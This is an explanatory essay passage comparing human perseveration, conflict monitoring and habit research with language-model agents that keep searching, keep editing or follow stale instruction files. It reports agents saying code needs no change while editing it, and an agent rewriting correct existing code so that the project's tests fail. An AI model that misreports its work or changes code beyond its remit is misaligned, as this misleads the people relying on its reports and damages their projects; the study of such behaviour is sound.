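Agents gave more correct answers when told their action limit, but mostly because the smaller models then answered on their last action. When the researchers doubled the limit to sixteen actions, these models waited until the sixteenth to answer. They made roughly twice as many calls to a failing tool and got no more answers right.

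The written rule told agents exactly when to stop, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B were the only open models that followed it at all, and both they and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it only partly. A charge for each search did not make the smaller models stop earlier. With the running count, the agent saw its own judgments and their total at every step, and had to weigh continuing against answering before it chose. Qwen2.5-7B gave many more correct answers with this setup, but only because it stopped early regardless of the evidence, so losing count can't be the main problem.

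More reasoning had a similar effect. When the tool never worked, letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before acting raised the share of questions it answered from memory from 11% to 97%. But when the tool was set to recover after two failures, the model with long reasoning answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

### Letting the harness stop the search

In the last remedy, the harness removed the search actions after the agent had judged five results in a row useless, leaving only the option to answer. This guaranteed a positive Δ, so the more informative results are how many questions the agents got right and when they stopped. The enforced rule raised average accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and doubling the limit no longer delayed their answers.

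Some of this improvement came simply from making the agents answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's judgments with random ones, keeping the share of "useless" verdicts the same. For Qwen2.5-7B, the real rule scored 4.5 percentage points higher than no help but only 1.1 higher than the random version. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were 2.6 and 2.1, so the timing mattered more. A simple program that checked whether a result shared enough words with the question worked about as well as the model's own judgment, so an engineer may not need to ask the model for its judgment.

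A fixed threshold can also be wrong. When the tool recovered only after five failures, the rule made Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B give up just before the tool started working, and their success rates fell by about 21 and 14 percentage points. A threshold of five suited the failures in this experiment, but a real search engine would need its own.

Real tools also tend to fail in less obvious ways than returning a paragraph on a different topic. When the irrelevant paragraphs were on the right topic, the open models still called 84% to 97% of them useless. After five useless results, the models answered more often than they had with off-topic paragraphs, but still on no more than 23% of questions.

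### Agents that call the code finished and keep editing

An agent can also say one thing and do another when its tools work. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to refactor 50 short programs that were already clean and ten good student projects. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. A simulated user asked for more refactoring ten times in a row, without saying what to change or why. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

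Most of the improvement in code quality came in the first round, but the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to stop on the short programs, first leaving the code unchanged in about the third round. But it started again when the user kept asking, and the lines it changed after first stopping averaged 6.7 times the length of the original program.

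Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited the code in the same round in which they said no change was needed. Of the rounds where Claude Opus 4.8 said this, it edited the code in 24% on the short programs and 72% on the student projects. For GPT-5.5 on the short programs, the figure was 4%.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The researchers used a keyword search to find the statements and checked its accuracy against rounds with no edits. By that check, 28% of the rounds it flagged were false alarms because the agent had edited the code. But the researchers also counted these same rounds as contradictions. If an agent wrote that one file was already well refactored and then improved another, the search could flag that round even though the agent had not contradicted itself. Someone would have to read the flagged rounds to find out how many contradictions were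 real. The finding that agents resumed editing after stopping doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on changes to the code.

Even a real contradiction might be a case of obedience. The user asked for more refactoring every time, and an agent can think a change unnecessary and still make it because its user wants it. Jiang and colleagues interpret the behaviour as excessive compliance. This fits one of their additional tests, in which the agents changed more code before stopping when the simulated user sounded like an expert and gave concrete directions.

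A researcher could separate compliance from perseveration by asking for refactoring once, telling the agent to continue only while it finds worthwhile changes, and then saying nothing more. If the agent kept editing after declaring the code finished, it would not be because a user had asked it to. The search experiment is closer to this design because nobody asked the agents to keep searching after the original question. Their instructions did tell them to use the collection, but allowing them to answer without it made little difference for two of the three smallest models.

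### Cues, training and enforced stopping

Therapists also use outside help to get people to act on what they know. Goal management training, which draws on Duncan's work on goal neglect, teaches people to stop at intervals, remind themselves of the main goal, divide it into steps and check their progress. In a trial published in 2000, Levine and colleagues randomly assigned people with traumatic brain injuries to a brief version of this training or to motor skills training. Only those who learned goal management improved on paper-and-pencil tasks that imitated everyday problems. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that brief training changes how people manage at home.

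A cue during the task can also help. In 2002, Manly and colleagues gave ten people with brain injuries a complex task that required them to divide their time between several jobs. The researchers played occasional tones and encouraged the patients to use them as reminders to think about their overall goal. With the tones, the patients did about as well as healthy people who worked without them.

The enforced rule differs from the tone because the harness removes the option of searching, while the tone leaves the person free to continue. The written rule and the running count are the closest equivalents of the tone. If small agents had the same problem as people with goal neglect, these reminders should have made them stop at the right time, but mostly they did not.

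The comparison isn't exact, because Duncan and Baddeley corrected people's mistakes over many trials of the same task, while each agent started every question with a new context and was never told that it had searched for too long. Zhang's team could test whether this difference matters by keeping several questions in one context and telling the agent each time it searched for too long. If the agent then began to stop after long runs of useless results, rather than just stopping sooner in every run, it would be responding more like the people who neglected the sign.

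### Whether the gap has the same cause

In both the frontal patients and the search agents, a correct judgment fails to control the next action. The best explanation for goal neglect is that other goals displace one the person understands, and a strong enough cue can restore it. There are at least two other explanations for the agents' behavior.

A correct answer to "Was that useful?" shows that the model can judge a result when asked, but not that it uses the judgment when choosing its next action. The models' continued searching can't be fully explained by a failure to judge results unless asked, because the open models often wrote in their own reasoning that a result was useless. Even with five such statements in a row in their context, the three smallest models answered on fewer than 1% of questions and otherwise searched again.

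The context also contained a growing series of searches, and a language model may continue that series as Gumaan's small models copied a failed call. If so, replacing the old searches with a short note that five attempts had found nothing should make the agent more likely to answer. Zhang and colleagues did not try this. Training could also have taught the models to search before answering without giving them enough practice at giving up on a tool that had stopped working. In that case, the agent would never have learned to stop when it judged that it should, whereas a patient with frontal damage has presumably lost that ability.

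Nobody has shown that the gap has the same cause in people and agents, and the weak effect of reminders on small agents suggests that it does not. Claude Sonnet 5's partial success suggests that better models may learn to stop when the evidence shows they should, but it is only one model, tested on 100 questions. Until agents do this reliably, engineers can have the harness end a search after a set number of useless results, chosen to suit the tool.

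## Detecting conflict between responses

Zhang's search agents judged one result after another useless and went on searching. A correct judgment can change what a person or an agent does next only if something connects the judgment to the action. Psychologists have proposed a mechanism called conflict monitoring that could make this connection in people. They suggest that the brain detects when incompatible responses are active at once and then increases control. If agents had a similar mechanism, it might help them stop at the right time.

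The Stroop task is the standard way to create such a conflict. A person sees the name of a colour and has to name the ink colour instead of reading the word. This is easy on a congruent trial, where the word and ink match, such as "red" in red ink. On an incongruent trial, such as "red" in green ink, people are slower and make more mistakes because they read the word automatically.

### How conflict could increase control

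Earlier theories explained how attention helps a person name the ink, but not how the brain detects that it needs more attention. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, set out to fill this gap. For the word "red" in green ink, their theory works like this:

1. The word activates the response "red", and the ink activates the response "green".
2. The two responses inhibit each other, and a separate unit measures how far both are active at once. This measurement is the conflict signal.
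3. A strong signal increases attention to the ink.
4. On the next trial, the word has less influence.

For two responses, the signal is:

conflict = *w* × *a*₁ × *a*₂

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the activations of the two responses, and *w* is how strongly they inhibit each other. Suppose *w* is 1. If "green" has an activation of 0.9 and "red" has 0.1, the conflict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If both have 0.5, the conflict is 0.25, nearly three times as high. If only one response is active, the conflict is zero.

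The formula gives the same result whichever response is correct. If "red" had 0.9 and "green" had 0.1, the person would probably give the wrong answer, but the conflict would still be only 0.09. Someone firmly set on an old response may therefore produce little conflict.

Mistakes can still produce a strong signal a moment later. People often answer before they have fully taken in what they see, so the correct response becomes active just after the wrong one. Scalp electrodes pick up a brief voltage change, the error-related negativity, which peaks about a tenth of a second after the muscles begin the wrong movement. Botvinick and colleagues think it reflects conflict between the two responses. In a study they cite, mistakes produced no such signal when people had to wait two seconds before answering, presumably because the responses were no longer competing by then.

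The theory also explains how healthy people adjust from one trial to the next. In the flanker task, people identify the middle letter of a row such as SSHSS. Misleading neighbours interfere less if the previous row was also misleading, an effect called conflict adaptation. Stroop interference also shrinks when incongruent trials are common, and people become slower and more accurate after a mistake. Botvinick and colleagues reproduced all three patterns in computer models of such tasks by letting the conflict signal adjust control.

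The 2001 model doesn't explain every adjustment. Words that usually appear in a conflicting colour cause less interference, even when they are mixed randomly with other words. In *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) showed that the model doesn't reproduce this effect. A general increase in attention after a difficult trial can't explain it, because the person doesn't know which word is coming next.

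### Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate

Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects conflict. Brain scans show more activity there on incongruent trials, especially when such trials are rare and people are less prepared for them. But scans can't show whether the task depends on that activity, so researchers have to test people with damage to the region.

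The results of these tests are mixed. *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict* (Boschin, Brkic and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which Fellows and Farah gave the Stroop task to four patients with damage to the upper part of the anterior cingulate. The patients were slower overall, but conflict impaired them no more than it did healthy people. *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts* reports that they also adjusted normally when the amount of conflict changed. Yet Modirrousta and Fellows tested five patients and concluded that this part of the brain is needed to predict errors quickly (*Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, 2008).

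*Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues, 2024), the largest study, compared where 176 patients had brain damage with how many ink colours they could name in two minutes. Poor performance depended on damage to the side of the left frontal lobe, not to the anterior cingulate. The same method did link the anterior cingulate to another task, listing words that begin with S, so it could detect effects of damage there. The study is good evidence that people can handle Stroop conflict without the anterior cingulate, but weaker evidence about adjustment between trials, because every word was incongruent and the score was a single total.

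When other treatments for severe OCD have failed, surgeons can destroy a small part of the anterior cingulate, and this operation allowed a more direct test of adjustment. In *Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neurons Mediate Ongoing Behavioral Adaptation*, Sheth, Mian and colleagues (2012) gave six patients a task during the operation. The patients saw three digits and had to press the button for the one that differed. Its position or the other two digits could suggest the wrong button. Many of the neurons recorded in the dorsal anterior cingulate fired faster when there was more conflict between responses.

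Four of the patients did the task again immediately after the surgeons destroyed the tissue. They made errors in 1.3% of trials, compared with 1.4% before, and conflict still slowed them down. But the previous trial no longer affected their speed. This suggests that the region helps people adjust to recent conflict, even if they don't need it to resolve conflict in the current trial. Practice is another possible explanation, since the patients had already done the task once.

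Boschin and colleagues found a different pattern in a version of the card-sorting test in which the rules "match by colour" and "match by shape" could point to different cards. Three patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex were no more affected by conflict than healthy people, but they no longer got faster when one conflict followed another. Three patients with anterior cingulate damage did not show significantly less of this adaptation than healthy people. The groups were tiny, and no two anterior cingulate patients had damage in the same place. The patients had also lived with their damage for an average of almost eleven years before the test, so other parts of the brain may have taken over the damaged areas' functions.

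The anterior cingulate may have more to do with finishing a goal than with conflict. *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion in humans* (Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 68 stroke patients who played a guessing game. Good news normally produces a brain signal that the researchers interpret as a sign of reaching a goal. In six patients with damage to the rear part of the right anterior cingulate, this signal almost disappeared. The researchers did not test whether these patients carried on with tasks they had finished, which is the question that matters most for perseveration.

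Clairis and Lopez-Persem note in *Debates on the dorsomedial prefrontal/dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* that researchers have associated this area with more than fifteen mental processes. The patient studies therefore count against the claim that people need the anterior cingulate to handle conflict, but they don't rule out conflict monitoring elsewhere in the brain.

### A strong alarm in OCD

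The error-related negativity tends to be larger in people with OCD than in healthy people. Gehring, Himle and Nisenson reported this in 2000, using a Stroop task. Yet people with OCD may repeat an action for hours, so a stronger signal doesn't always make it easier to stop an action that isn't working.

One explanation is that the alarm itself drives the repetition. Suppose a woman locks her front door but still feels that something is wrong, so she checks the lock. If checking doesn't remove the feeling, she has the same reason to check again. A stronger alarm would probably make her check more. The factory worker, by contrast, kept drawing circles without noticing anything wrong.

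The brain recordings fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they measure responses to quick laboratory mistakes, not to a ritual at home. The larger response may also be specific to errors. When Sheth and colleagues scanned four of their patients before surgery, conflict produced about as much activity in the anterior cingulate as it had in healthy volunteers in earlier studies.

A strong error signal can therefore accompany repetition, and perhaps cause it. Similarly, a coding agent that received more warnings of possible errors might keep running the same check unless it also had a rule for when to accept the result.

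### Stroop conflict in models

Language models also make more mistakes on incongruent trials, often many more than people do. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 openly released models a text version of the Stroop task, in which a written label replaced the ink. They compared the results with existing data from people who had done the ordinary task:

| | People | 54 models, on average |
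|---|---|---|
| Correct on congruent trials | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Correct on incongruent trials | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Answered with the word on incongruent trials | 4.2% | 37.6% |

The gap was much smaller for the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. On average, conflict raised their error rate by 4.3 percentage points more than it raised people's, and the uncertainty was large enough that there may be no difference. Only three of the nine showed more interference than people. But across all 54 models, the trend with size was not statistically reliable.

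These figures don't compare people and models on quite the same task. The models had no time limit, and nobody gave the text version to people. Hou and colleagues also did not test closed models, and 51 of the 54 models answered without reasoning first. So the results show that many open models are easily distracted when they answer directly, but we can infer little from them about the strongest current agents.

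Images produce a similar effect. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 models that take both images and text. The tasks included coloured words, and photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". Average accuracy fell from 85.2% on congruent trials to 56.7% on incongruent ones. On the ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks, the larger models did about equally well on congruent and incongruent trials.

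The "computation" in the title refers to the number of parameters, not to longer reasoning. Wang and colleagues compare a larger model to a person with more time to answer, but a larger model has different weights and often different training, while the person stays the same. More parameters didn't always help. When a task combined two conflicts, the small models guessed on all trials, while the larger models did better than chance on congruent trials and worse than chance on incongruent ones. The larger models were apparently good enough at the task for the wrong cue to mislead them.

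A closer test of the 2001 theory is whether models adapt after a conflict. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) showed 13 models pictures of two coloured words and asked for both ink colours in order. Hu measured the probability each model gave the correct second colour when the second word was incongruent. In 12 of the 13 models, this probability was higher if the first word was also incongruent. The exception, Qwen2.5 VL 72B, got every answer right, so the task may have been too easy for it to show the effect.

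Hu also looked inside one small model, InternVL 3.5 4B, for features (patterns of internal activity) that were stronger when there was conflict. Hu found a group of them and switched it off. The model's error rate on an incongruent second word changed like this:

| First word | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Turning these features off barely changed performance on congruent second words, so they helped the model name the right colour when the word named a different one. But they don't seem to have caused the model to adapt, because even with them off, it made far fewer errors when the first word had also been incongruent. Surgery had the opposite effect on Sheth's patients, removing their adaptation but leaving their ability to handle conflict intact.

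The adaptation also has simpler explanations. Hu notes that a conflicting first word may make the instructions clearer by showing why the difference between word and ink matters. The features were also active in many other contexts, so they may do something more general than respond to conflict. Hu's experiment shows that a model can contain features it needs to handle conflict, but not that it monitors conflict as the theory describes.

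### Coding agents that report a conflict and follow the old file

Coding agents face a more practical conflict. Developers often give them an instruction file that describes how a project's code should look, then change the code and forget to update the file. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a programming library, one such file still listed version 18 for 13 days.

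In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (October 2026), Xu and Wu tested what agents do in this situation. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might ask for progress messages with Python's "print" command, while the code used a logging system. Each project came with a feature request that required four or five such choices but did not mention conventions.

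Xu and Wu tested Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project twice with the ordinary instructions and twice with one extra sentence, for 320 runs in all. The extra sentence told the agent to follow the existing code whenever the code and documentation conflicted, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

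| | Claude Code, without → with the sentence | Codex CLI, without → with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 7.5% → 94.4% | 0.8% → 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 → 80 of 80 | 2 → 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 → 0 | 20 → 0 |
| Runs that passed all the tests | 80 → 80 | 63 → 80 |

Without the sentence, Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time and still followed the out-of-date file in 86% of its choices. The agent may not have regarded this as a mistake, although it resembles a person recognising a mistake and repeating it. In one reply, it described the existing code as going against the instruction file. That could have been correct, because a team may write down a new convention before updating the old code. The request did not specify which source was out of date.

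Xu and Wu attribute the choice to how each source reaches the model. Claude Code inserts the file into the context with a statement that the model must follow it exactly, while the project's code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden in a web page or a file can't take control of an agent. On this explanation, the agents followed a sensible general rule in a case where it gave the wrong result.

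The effect of the sentence supports this explanation, because the sentence left the old file in place and added an instruction about which source should take precedence. It also included a request to report every inconsistency, which Xu and Wu did not test separately. But Claude Code was already reporting the conflict without the sentence, so that request probably doesn't explain why its choices changed.

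Zhang's search agents responded much less to a written rule to stop after five useless results. The two experiments used different models, so the difference may reflect capability. The rules also differed. A search agent had to keep track of its results and then give up searching, whereas a coding agent only had to know which of two conventions to use, and could finish its task either way.

In 20 runs without the sentence, Codex CLI removed the conflict by rewriting the existing code to match the file, and in 17 of them the project's own tests then failed. In one run, it replaced a component that the tests needed to import. An agent trained simply to reduce conflict might learn to make such changes more often, because changing the correct source removes a disagreement just as well as changing the wrong one.

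### From a conflict signal to giving up a goal

None of these experiments shows a conflict signal making an agent drop a goal. Hu's models had to name colours and had no option to give up. Xu and Wu's agents abandoned a fixed means but kept the end, since they changed how they wrote a feature while still trying to build it.

The conflict formula suggests that a signal of this kind might not help an agent to stop, because conflict is high only when both responses are active. If we roughly treat an action's probability as its activation, an agent that is 99% likely to search again and 1% likely to answer has a conflict of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an evenly divided agent. Most of Zhang's search agents hardly ever stopped, even after a run of useless results. If they were never likely to stop, there was almost no conflict to detect, even if the model could clearly judge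 that the results were useless.

Cipolotti and colleagues raise a related objection to the theory itself. Whether two actions conflict depends on what the person is trying to do, so a useful conflict detector would already need information about the goal and how each action affects it. But the detector is supposed to inform the control system that works this out. The objection matters more for an agent that should be questioning its goal than in the Stroop task, where the experimenter has fixed the goal and there is one right answer. Detecting a conflict between two search terms can help the agent choose a better search, but it gives the agent no reason to stop searching.

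Researchers could test the idea in an open model. They would look for features that become active when the evidence for both continuing and stopping is strong. They could then strengthen those features in an agent whose search tool has failed, and in another whose tool still works. If only the first agent stopped sooner, and strengthening unrelated features had no such effect, the features would have a role similar to the one Botvinick and colleagues proposed for the conflict signal. If both agents stopped sooner, the researchers would only have shown that strengthening the features makes the model give up.

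## Working for a reward that has lost its value

As Cipolotti and colleagues pointed out, a conflict detector is of little use without existing information about what each action is for. Psychologists can test whether an action depends on this information with a procedure called outcome devaluation. They train an animal or a person to earn a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the action stops. An action that stops is goal-directed, meaning that the animal or person chose it for its expected outcome, while one that continues is habitual, meaning that a cue triggers it whatever the outcome is now worth.

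### Rats that press for food they no longer want

Adams and Dickinson developed the standard test with rats in the early 1980s:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter spoils the pellets for the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by giving it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating them.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

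The lever must deliver no pellets in the last step, because a rat that received more of them could learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rat can stop early only by combining two things it already knows, that the lever produces pellets and that it no longer wants them.

Rats with moderate training press a lever less for the spoiled food. After extensive training they keep pressing, although *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that experimenters have not always been able to repeat this result.

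According to *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Gillan and Robbins, 2014), damage to the inner part of the upper striatum makes a rat's pressing habitual, while disrupting the outer part keeps it goal-directed even after long training. These opposite effects are the main reason for thinking that two separate systems compete to control an action.

### Slips of action in OCD

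Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning*, adapted the test for 21 people with OCD and 30 healthy people. A screen showed a closed box with a picture of a fruit on the door. Pressing the correct one of two keys opened the box, and the fruit inside was worth points. For example, if the door showed grapes, the right-hand key might open it to reveal cherries. Each person had twelve tries with each of six boxes.

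Twenty people from each group later took the "slips of action" test. At the start of each round, the screen showed all six prizes, with a cross over the two that would now lose them a point. Each box then appeared for one second, and people had to press only for the prizes that weren't crossed out. They received no feedback until the end.

| | People with OCD | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed when the prize still had value | 77% | 72% |
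| Pressed when the prize would cost a point | 64% | 40% |
| Knew which key opened each box | 78% | 84% |
| Knew which fruit was inside | 39% | 72% |

The patients learned what to press about as well as healthy people did, but they were worse at learning which prize it would get them. Patients who knew less about the prizes made more slips, and so did those with more severe symptoms. On two of the boxes, the fruit on the door was the same as the fruit inside, so there was little to remember. The patients pressed for worthless prizes only 41% of the time on these boxes, which suggests that many of their slips on the other boxes came from not knowing what was inside. But 41% was still higher than the 23% for healthy people.

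One patient, "Mr. J", described doing the task. He found the keys easy, saying "My hands knew what to do with those", and the fruits much harder. He tried at first to keep track of everything, but that was too much, so he decided to concentrate on pressing the right buttons. At least some of his slips therefore came from a deliberate choice to simplify a fast and difficult task, which is not what psychologists mean by a habit.

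Nineteen of the 21 patients were also taking medication, and none of the healthy people were.

### Why someone might keep going

Rigoux and colleagues point out that the habit theory of OCD allows for two different faults. The link from cue to action may be too strong (excess habit), or the system that considers outcomes may be too weak to override an ordinary habit (weak goal-directed control). Devaluation alone can't distinguish them. Suppose the goal-directed system contributes 2 units to a healthy person's urge to press a key and the habit system contributes 1. Devaluing the prize removes the 2 units, which leaves a third of the urge. Half the urge would remain if the habit were twice as strong (2 units out of 4), but also if goal-directed control were half as strong (1 out of 2).

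Gillan and colleagues favoured weak goal-directed control as the explanation, and stated that their data did not imply exaggerated habit formation. The best evidence for excess habit comes from a later experiment in which people learned to press a pedal when a warning appeared, to avoid an electric shock. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, which made the warning for that wrist harmless. After a little training, patients with OCD were as good as healthy people at no longer responding to the harmless warning, but after more training they kept responding to it more often than healthy people did.

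Even this result could instead mean that more training gave everyone a stronger habit, which only the healthy people could override. *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* linked patients' persistence to unusual activity in the caudate, a part of the striatum that earlier research had associated with goal-directed behaviour. Gillan and Robbins also describe a gambling task in which patients relied less than healthy people on comparing possible outcomes. Excess habit can't explain this difference, because no choice was repeated often enough to become a habit.

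A third explanation is that compulsions are goal-directed after all. A woman who washes her hands forty times may believe that stopping would be disastrous, or she may only want to have washed properly and never feel sure that she has. Barahona-Corrêa, Camacho and colleagues (2015) describe both possibilities in *From Thought to Action*, the first as overvaluing an action or outcome and the second as excessive uncertainty about whether the action was done properly. In either case, she still values the outcome, although it looks worthless to an onlooker.

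Gillan and Robbins suggest the reverse: the habit may come first and the fear later, when a person who can't stop washing concludes that there must be something to be afraid of. In the shock experiment, neither patients' expectation of a shock nor their skin responses suggested that they persisted because of lingering fear. For the foot pedals, that is evidence against the third explanation. It is weaker evidence about a ritual at home, where no experimenter can remove the threat of the feared illness.

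The habit theories have a similar difficulty explaining attempts to avoid harm. *Motivation and value influences* (Voon, Baek and colleagues, 2015) used a task with two successive choices, in which each first choice usually led to the same second choice. A person who plans ahead takes account of whether a win followed the usual route or a rare one. The researchers used people's choices to estimate a weight *w*, which is 1 for someone who always plans this way and 0 for someone who just repeats whatever was rewarded. When people played to win money, *w* averaged 0.22 in 48 patients and 0.33 in 96 healthy people. When they played to avoid losing it, the groups did not differ significantly. Compulsions are mostly attempts to avoid harm, so a difference here would matter most for the theories. Even when playing to win, the patients who were not taking antidepressants didn't differ clearly from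 healthy people, although there were only 17 of them.

### Five attempts to create a habit

If repetition builds habits, long training should make healthy people insensitive to devaluation, as it does rats. By 2018 only one experiment had found this. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts, the last two of which tried to repeat that experiment:

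| What people worked for | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 2 tries per cue | 33 tries per cue |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 4 tries per cue | 48 or 96 tries per cue |
| Coins | 32 tries per cue | 160 tries per cue |
| Snacks (two experiments) | 1 day | 3 days |

None of the five experiments found that longer training reliably made people less sensitive to a reward's loss of value. In the last one, the group trained for three days had pressed an average of 11,407 times and the group trained for one day 2,105 times, but after eating their fill of a snack, both groups cut back equally on pressing for it.

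De Wit and colleagues take this as evidence of weak goal-directed control rather than excess habit. If thousands of presses don't make a healthy person insensitive to a reward's loss of value, it is hard to believe that twelve tries with a box of fruit gave patients an overpowering habit. Defenders of excess habit can reply that the training was too short. De Wit's team acknowledge this, and cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit. People with OCD might also form habits unusually fast, even if the training failed to create them in healthy people.

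Two other teams drew almost the opposite conclusion from similar failures. They proposed that the snack task creates habits within a day, so further training adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many people had still wanted the snack. Someone who is full can keep earning popcorn to eat later, which is goal-directed behaviour. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their behaviour, including 77% of those with three days of training and 56% of those with one. If anything, longer training made people more sensitive to the devaluation.

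Persistence in a devaluation test shows a habit only if the devaluation worked, and the students who adjusted least tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. The correlation was modest (0.32), so it leaves much of the persistence unexplained, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar, weaker correlations in the two earlier teams' data.

That caution applies to *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (Sallie, Casero and colleagues, 2025), which trained 443 adults to avoid a scream or a scraping noise and then turned one of the sounds down to 15% of its volume. People who kept avoiding the quiet sound reported more compulsive behaviour, such as heavy drinking and gambling, but low mood and anxiety statistically accounted for the whole connection. Distress may make people more habitual, and it may also make even a faint scream seem worth avoiding.

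Long practice does affect healthy people, but the effect appears in a different test. In an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, people practised responding to pictures and then had to learn new responses to some of them. Longer practice led to more old responses, but only when people had very little time to prepare. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, applied the same time pressure to devaluation. After six days and 1,440 training trials, 28 people had to swap some responses. With less than half a second to prepare, they were right 89% of the time on unchanged pictures and 64% on changed ones, and the gap shrank when they had longer. Another 29 people, with the same training, had to withhold their response when the outcome was worthless. They did so about 83% of the time when they had the least time to prepare, and extra time hardly helped.

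So habits probably grow with practice in people, but devaluation tests mostly measure how well a person keeps track of outcomes and uses them. On that reading, weak goal-directed control best explains what patients do in the laboratory, but it may not be the best explanation of their rituals.

### Stored value and computed value

Simple learning programs make the difference between habit and goal-directed action exact. Imagine two programs that have each learned to press a lever for food. The first stores a single number for the action and adjusts it after every press:

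new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

After enough rewarded presses, the stored value is 1. Now the food becomes worthless, but the program discovers this away from the lever, so nothing changes the number attached to pressing. When the program returns, it still values pressing at 1. Only unrewarded presses can lower that value. With a learning rate of 0.1, each one removes a tenth of what is left:

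| Unrewarded presses since devaluation | Stored value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0 |

The second program doesn't store a value for pressing. It keeps a record of what pressing leads to, and works out the value each time:

value of pressing = probability that pressing produces food × current worth of food

Before devaluation, this is 1 × 1 = 1. Once the food is worth nothing, it is 1 × 0 = 0, and the program stops pressing immediately.

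The test is clearer if each program also has a second lever, for a food that is still good. Neither lever delivers food during the test, so the first program's stored values for the two levers fall together and it never prefers one. The second program immediately chooses the lever for the good food.

Researchers call the first kind of learner model-free and the second model-based, where the "model" is a record of what leads to what, not a language model. Psychologists describe a habit as an action that is no longer chosen with its outcome in mind. This is literally true of the program's action, because the stored number contains no information about what the program earned. The program also responds to interventions as the theory says a habit should. Devaluing the food has no immediate effect, unrewarded practice weakens the action, and adding a record of outcomes would restore sensitivity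 to them. The program is therefore a real analogue of habit as the theory describes it, and it can't be imitating a description of habits because it has never read anything.

The match with people is less certain. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning did better on devaluation tests, while their reliance on model-free learning made no difference. A purely model-free program would also be insensitive to devaluation after its first few rewards, whereas rats become insensitive only after long training. To reproduce the rats' behavior, a program needs both model-based and model-free values, with a balance between them that shifts with practice.

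The stored value also fades too quickly. Mr. J had lived with OCD for 31 years, but the program would lose nine tenths of its urge after 22 unrewarded tries. One possible explanation is that the ritual still earns something. Gillan and colleagues suggest that when someone washes and then doesn't fall ill, the relief may reinforce the washing. If each wash brought relief worth 0.5, the stored value would settle at 0.5 instead of falling to zero. But then the reward has not lost all its value, and the habit explanation becomes harder to distinguish from the one in which the person is still getting something they want.

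### What reward means for a language-model agent

A rat's food is still there after training, but an agent's reward normally stops when training does, and its weights stop changing too. This is like setting the learning rate to zero in the stored-value program, so that a stored value of 1 would stay at 1 however many times the action went unrewarded. An agent can still change its behaviour in use, but only in response to what it reads in its context.

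It is therefore unclear what devaluing an agent's reward would mean. Suppose a company trained a coding agent by giving it points for adding an entry to a project's changelog, a file that lists every change. The team has since stopped using the file, but the agent still writes the entries. The company could do three things, and each would test something different.

The company could stop giving points for entries and resume training. The agent would probably write fewer entries over time, but this would be ordinary unlearning, like the stored value fading with each unrewarded press. The decline wouldn't show whether the agent had been writing entries for the sake of the result. If the company changed the scoring system without further training, the change wouldn't affect the agent.

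The company could tell the agent that nobody reads the changelog any more. Experimenters devalue fruit and coins for people in the same way. This is close to cancelling the task, except that the agent has to work out for itself that the entries are now pointless. If the agent stopped, it would show that it can use the information. But language models are trained on many examples of people dropping a chore once nobody needs it, so stopping wouldn't show that the agent normally weighs up outcomes before it acts.

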